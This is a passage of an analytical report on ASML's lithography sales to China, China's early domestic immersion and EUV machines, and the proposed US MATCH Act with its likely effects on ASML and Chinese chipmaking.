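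The third error is weaker evidence than the first two because in January 2026 ASML underestimated demand everywhere. In 2025, though, the surprise was specific to China. Dassen wrote in ASML's annual report that DUV sales there had been stronger than expected, while ordinary chip manufacturing elsewhere "remained weak". Customers in China were evidently placing new orders, or bringing old ones forward, faster than ASML had planned.

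A year after predicting the decline, Fouquet said that demand in China was still strong and that factory construction there should support it in 2027 and beyond, according to Zhang.

The causes of China's purchases seem to have changed over time. Old orders and spare machines probably explain most of the surge in 2023 and early 2024, and the new rules seem to have affected when customers wanted delivery. Continued factory building explains the second half of 2025 and a forecast of about €9 billion in 2026, which the earlier causes do not. It is harder to say how much of that building is for older chips. Dassen said in July 2026 that the additional Chinese demand came mainly from logic chips for the domestic market, as 钛媒体 reported, but logic chips include both simple controllers for washing machines and processors for artificial intelligence. The machine models don't show which chips the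 factories will make either, since the NXT:1980Di, which heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025) names among the models ASML may still sell to China, can be used for both older and more advanced chips.

### What the House committee found

In October 2025 the US House Select Committee on China published an inquiry into Chinese purchases from the five largest makers of chip equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the US companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The committee found that Chinese customers had spent $38 billion with the five in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, and accounted for about 39% of their combined sales. It objected that differences between US, Japanese and Dutch rules let foreign suppliers sell to some Chinese factories that US suppliers could not, but it did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. According to Caixin Global's summary, the committee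 cited ASML's strong sales in China to argue that equipment makers had benefited despite the controls.

ASML's €10.2 billion in sales to China was worth about $11 billion at the average exchange rate of 2024, or somewhat under a third of the committee's total. ASML accounted for roughly half of the growth in that total. The 66% rise amounts to about $15 billion, and ASML's sales to China grew by about $8 billion over the same two years. Measuring from 2022 makes ASML's increase look especially steep, because the company left many Chinese orders unfilled that year.

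By the committee's total, China's share of the five companies' combined sales was slightly higher than its share of ASML's, so the surge extended beyond lithography. Factory construction would produce this pattern, because a new factory needs etching, deposition and inspection equipment as well as lithography machines. So would a general effort to buy equipment before the rules tightened further. A backlog at ASML would not by itself lead Chinese factories to buy so much from other suppliers.

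## China's own machines and the proposed US ban, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Chinese factories were spending close to €10 billion a year with ASML, while Chinese companies were trying to build machines to replace ASML's. In July 2026 The Information, a US technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion machines. By then, members of the US Congress were promoting the MATCH Act, which would stop ASML from selling any immersion machines to China. The harm to China would depend largely on how soon its factories can get usable Chinese-made machines.

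### The first Chinese immersion machines

For two decades China's main hope in lithography was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002 with state backing. It sold dry scanners with a resolution of about 90 nm, but an immersion machine for 28 nm chips, expected from around 2021, did not go into regular production. The US government put SMEE on its Entity List in December 2022. In September 2024 China's industry ministry promoted a domestic dry scanner with a resolution of 65 nm and an overlay error of 8 nm, more than three times the 2.40 nm limit in the Dutch export rules. The ministry did not name the scanner's maker.

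The immersion machine that SMIC has been testing since September 2025 comes from a younger company, Shanghai Yuliangsheng Technology. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), citing a report by The Information, says the new production programme drew its engineers from several Chinese firms, including Yuliangsheng. The two people who described the programme would not name the manufacturer. Most of the parts are Chinese, but some critical ones still come from Japan, and late supplier deliveries have limited output in 2026.

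The first machines were due in 2026 at SMIC, at the chip manufacturer Hua Hong and at the memory maker CXMT. In *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, Li (2026) described the programme as moving "towards limited commercial deployment". Neither article reports a completed delivery, only that production had started and deliveries were planned. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day on the news.

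The manufacturer aims for about five machines in 2026, less than 4% of the 130 immersion machines that ASML expects to ship. It plans about 20 for 2027. ASML intends to raise its immersion capacity by 30% that year, to roughly 170 machines, so the Chinese total would be about 12% of ASML's. @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, puts the number of advanced ASML scanners already running in China at about 350. At 20 a year, a Chinese manufacturer would need more than 17 years to build as many.

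### From a working machine to steady production

Counting machines also overstates Chinese manufacturers' progress, because a machine that prints a good test wafer may still be of little use to a factory. ChinaTechNews reports that the Chinese machines trail ASML's in performance, reliability and build quality, and that approving one for a production line can take months.

Overlay is one reason. A machine has to stay accurate across the whole wafer for weeks, while its lens warms up and its parts wear. It also has to work alongside the ASML machines already in the factory. Every lens distorts the pattern slightly differently, so two layers printed on different makers' machines tend to line up worse than two printed on the same machine. A factory could start by using the Chinese machine for layers with coarse patterns, where an error of a few nanometres does no harm, but that would not help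 much with 7 nm chips.

Output and uptime matter as much. An immersion machine exposes a wafer in small fields, and the table carrying the wafer must move quickly from one field to the next and settle within nanometres each time. ASML's machines do this fast enough to process 300 wafers an hour. Shortfalls in speed and uptime multiply. As a hypothetical example, if a new machine managed 150 wafers an hour and ran 70% of the time, while ASML's ran 95% of the time, the new machine would average 105 wafers an hour against 285 for ASML's. Five of the new machines would then process fewer wafers than two of ASML's.

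Nikon's experience suggests that even a good machine may not sell. @lithos_graphein, an anonymous writer who claims 30 years in semiconductor lithography, thinks the Japanese company builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's but still cannot get them into advanced factories. If the writer is right, part of the difficulty is persuading a factory to rebuild its process around an unfamiliar machine, when any mistake means losing finished chips.

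### The EUV prototype and its light source

China's EUV effort is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype by reverse-engineering ASML's technology. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to make chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described the machine as a prototype that had made no chips.

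In October 2026, Chinese developers showed a 15-watt EUV light source. ASML's current sources deliver roughly 600 watts. Photoresist needs a fixed dose of light, so the weaker source must shine on each field about forty times as long.

ASML's machine exposes 230 wafers an hour, or one every 15.7 seconds. If exposure took all of that time, a 15-watt source would need about 626 seconds per wafer, or about 6 wafers an hour. But moving the wafer takes part of the time, and a weaker source does not lengthen that part. If movement takes half of the 15.7 seconds, the 15-watt source would need about 321 seconds per wafer, or 11 wafers an hour. The estimate of 6 to 11 assumes that the mirrors, resist and wafer table are as good as those in ASML's machine, and that both power figures refer to the light entering the scanner's optics.

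For a chip with ten EUV layers, one such machine running without a break could finish 400 to 800 wafers a month, compared with about 16,500 for ASML's machine. The lower rate is enough for experiments but far too low for an ordinary commercial factory.

ASML's light sources were at about this level in the early 2010s, and in 2017 the company first demonstrated 250 watts, the power its customers wanted for mass production. Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing which approach worked. But with a brighter source, China would still need the mirrors and precision of a production machine, which are also hard to achieve.

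### Forecasts

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a US group that forecasts the development of AI, expected China to produce immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews, which adds that ASML had 98.7% of the market, presents the report of Chinese production a month later as an embarrassment for that forecast. The report is compatible with the forecast, since five machines a year is hardly commercial scale. If China made twenty machines in 2027 and they were in regular use, that would be a better reason to think the forecast too slow.

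@lithos_graphein also expects slow progress and rejects estimates that China will be able to make the restricted immersion machines by 2030. Their main reason is that Chinese factories will build their processes around ASML's immersion machines as long as they can buy some, so a domestic manufacturer will not get the customers it needs to improve its own machines.

Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) similarly reports that in October 2026 Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, did not regard Chinese makers as a competitive threat, because he thought they had not made significant progress and lacked motivation. Fouquet has an interest in reassuring investors, and his remark about motivation also fits ASML's argument that a ban would motivate Chinese makers.

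Most of these forecasts therefore assume that ASML can keep selling to China. They are less useful for predicting what would happen if the US Congress ended those sales.

### What the MATCH Act would do

A bipartisan group of lawmakers announced the MATCH Act in early April 2026. MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the Senate version, *S. 4281* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version on 22 April.

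One of the bill's two kinds of prohibition applies to whole countries. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the commerce secretary would have to identify "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries cannot make themselves, such as immersion machines. ASML could then no longer sell a 1980i to any factory in China, even one that makes 28 nm chips for cars.

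The other prohibition applies to SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, Huawei and the flash memory maker YMTC. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says the bill would cut off "all foreign exports, servicing, and technical support" to their facilities. If so, the five companies would probably lose access to dry DUV machines as well.

Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026 and the period began that day, it would end on 19 May 2027. Supporters describe the test for allies differently. *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, refers to allies matching US restrictions, while Ricketts's office refers to allies that "cannot demonstrate progress". A Dutch government that had opened talks but not changed its controls might meet the test Ricketts's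 office describes but not FDD Action's.

If the allies failed, the Department of Commerce would have to apply the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule, from which it had exempted Dutch exports in December 2024. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill as the end of a grace period in which the United States tightened its rules first and let the Netherlands and Japan follow. A company that defied the new controls could in theory face fines, seizure of assets and the loss of US technology. ASML could hardly risk losing US technology, since its light-source factory is in San Diego.

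### Servicing in the House and Senate texts

Sources disagree about how the House and Senate bills treat servicing. Ricketts's office says that the Senate bill prohibits servicing "chokepoint" equipment anywhere in a country of concern. @lithos_graphein, writing on 23 November, also attributes the end of servicing to the Senate version. But ChinaTechNews says that the bill approved by the House committee covers servicing and technical assistance, and ChinaTalk says that the two texts differ mainly in tone. These accounts would be consistent if the House text ended servicing only for the five companies and the Senate text ended it throughout China.

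Negotiators have since moved away from an outright ban. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that ASML would instead need US permission to service restricted machines in China. The effect would depend on which applications the Department of Commerce approved. Refusing all of them would amount to a ban, but if it allowed routine repairs, ASML could keep the 350 machines running.

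### The defence bill

The sponsors have tried to pass the MATCH Act by attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that senators planned to add it along with two bills on AI chips. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), but the two chambers still had to agree on a common text.

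Support grew after allegations that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with someone US authorities suspected of spying for China. On 12 November the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills.

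As of 5 December, Congress had not yet held the final vote. 葉 (2026) reported in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that lawmakers planned to hold it before the holiday recess. Passage looks likely but isn't certain. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied to remove a similar measure on chips from that year's defence bill. This time the White House has told European officials only that the MATCH Act is Congress's initiative, according to a senior European official whom 葉 cites.

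### European opposition and the cost to ASML

The Dutch government calls the bill an unacceptable extension of US law to other countries. In November members of the Dutch parliament urged the government to resist it, and some called for protective measures at the European level, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must settle export controls through discussion rather than have one side impose them. The objection is mainly to the US deciding for its allies. The Netherlands has tightened its own rules three times since 2023 and could in principle adopt the US list within the 150 days. But doing so under an American deadline would be hard to defend in parliament, where members have just urged the government to refuse.

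IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That is most of ASML's expected 2026 sales in China, so the figure is close to a worst case in which ASML loses nearly all of that market and finds no other buyers. According to 葉, JPMorgan estimates that the controls would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. China accounts for about 20% of sales in 2026, so the loss would be about half of what China now contributes. A partial loss is more plausible. Less advanced factories in China could still buy dry machines, and ASML is expanding its immersion capacity to meet demand, which suggests that customers elsewhere would buy some of the machines China could not.

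### Whether a ban would slow China down

The sponsors' case rests on China's current dependence on these machines. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without them "China can't make their own chips", and probably would not be able to for years. This overstates the case, because the machines already in China would not stop on the day of a ban. But the figures support the weaker claim that a ban would reduce output for several years. If a lack of parts stopped only a tenth of the 350 machines, China would lose 35. Its own industry plans to build about 25 in 2026 and 2027 combined, and each would probably do less work than an ASML machine.

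ASML replies that a ban would speed up its Chinese rivals. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are the first customers for the Chinese immersion machine, and the bill names all three. If they could no longer buy from ASML, they would have to use slower, less accurate Chinese machines, and their engineers would help improve those machines. China's progress in other equipment gives this argument some support. James describes Chinese makers of etching and deposition equipment as much further ahead than those in lithography, and American suppliers of such equipment have faced strict US controls since 2022. But the comparison is loose because lithography machines are much harder to build. SMIC also began testing a Chinese immersion machine while it could still get some of ASML's, so Chinese companies do not need a complete ban to start looking for alternatives.

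@lithos_graphein expects that if ASML withdrew, a local company, Shanghai Aishengna, would service the 350 scanners left behind and copy them part by part. They value the scanners at more than $25 billion but attach even more importance to the data the machines generate, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which the factories have no access to. A Chinese company with that data could learn how the machines behave over years of production, which it cannot learn from a few prototypes.

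The risk is real, but ASML's presence in China only partly guards against it. Chinese factories own these machines and could take one apart today, though they would lose a productive machine and perhaps ASML's support for the others. Under a ban on servicing, they would have no support left to lose and could study broken machines instead of sacrificing working ones. Still, an engineer who takes apart a lens can learn its shape but not how to polish another to the same accuracy. The EUV team had former ASML engineers and reverse-engineered ASML's technology, but at last report its machine had produced light and no chips. The argument about data is harder to judge from outside, because it depends on whether Chinese engineers could extract and interpret the data without ASML's software.

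Much of the disagreement depends on whether Chinese makers mainly lack customers or parts. If they mainly lack customers willing to accept an inferior machine, a ban would give them those customers, and ASML and @lithos_graphein are right to worry. A ban on ASML's machines would do little for them if they mainly lack parts, and pressure on Japan to match US controls could make that shortage worse. The Information reports that supplier delays limit output in 2026, which favours the sponsors' case for the next few years. The report is weaker evidence about the 2030s, when Chinese suppliers may have caught up and the makers would need customers more than parts.

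The softened servicing clause would reduce the danger that @lithos_graphein describes if the Department of Commerce granted licences. ASML's engineers would stay in the factories, and its customers would still have something to lose by opening the machines. But the ban on new immersion machines would remain, and so would the incentive for every Chinese factory to try a domestic one.
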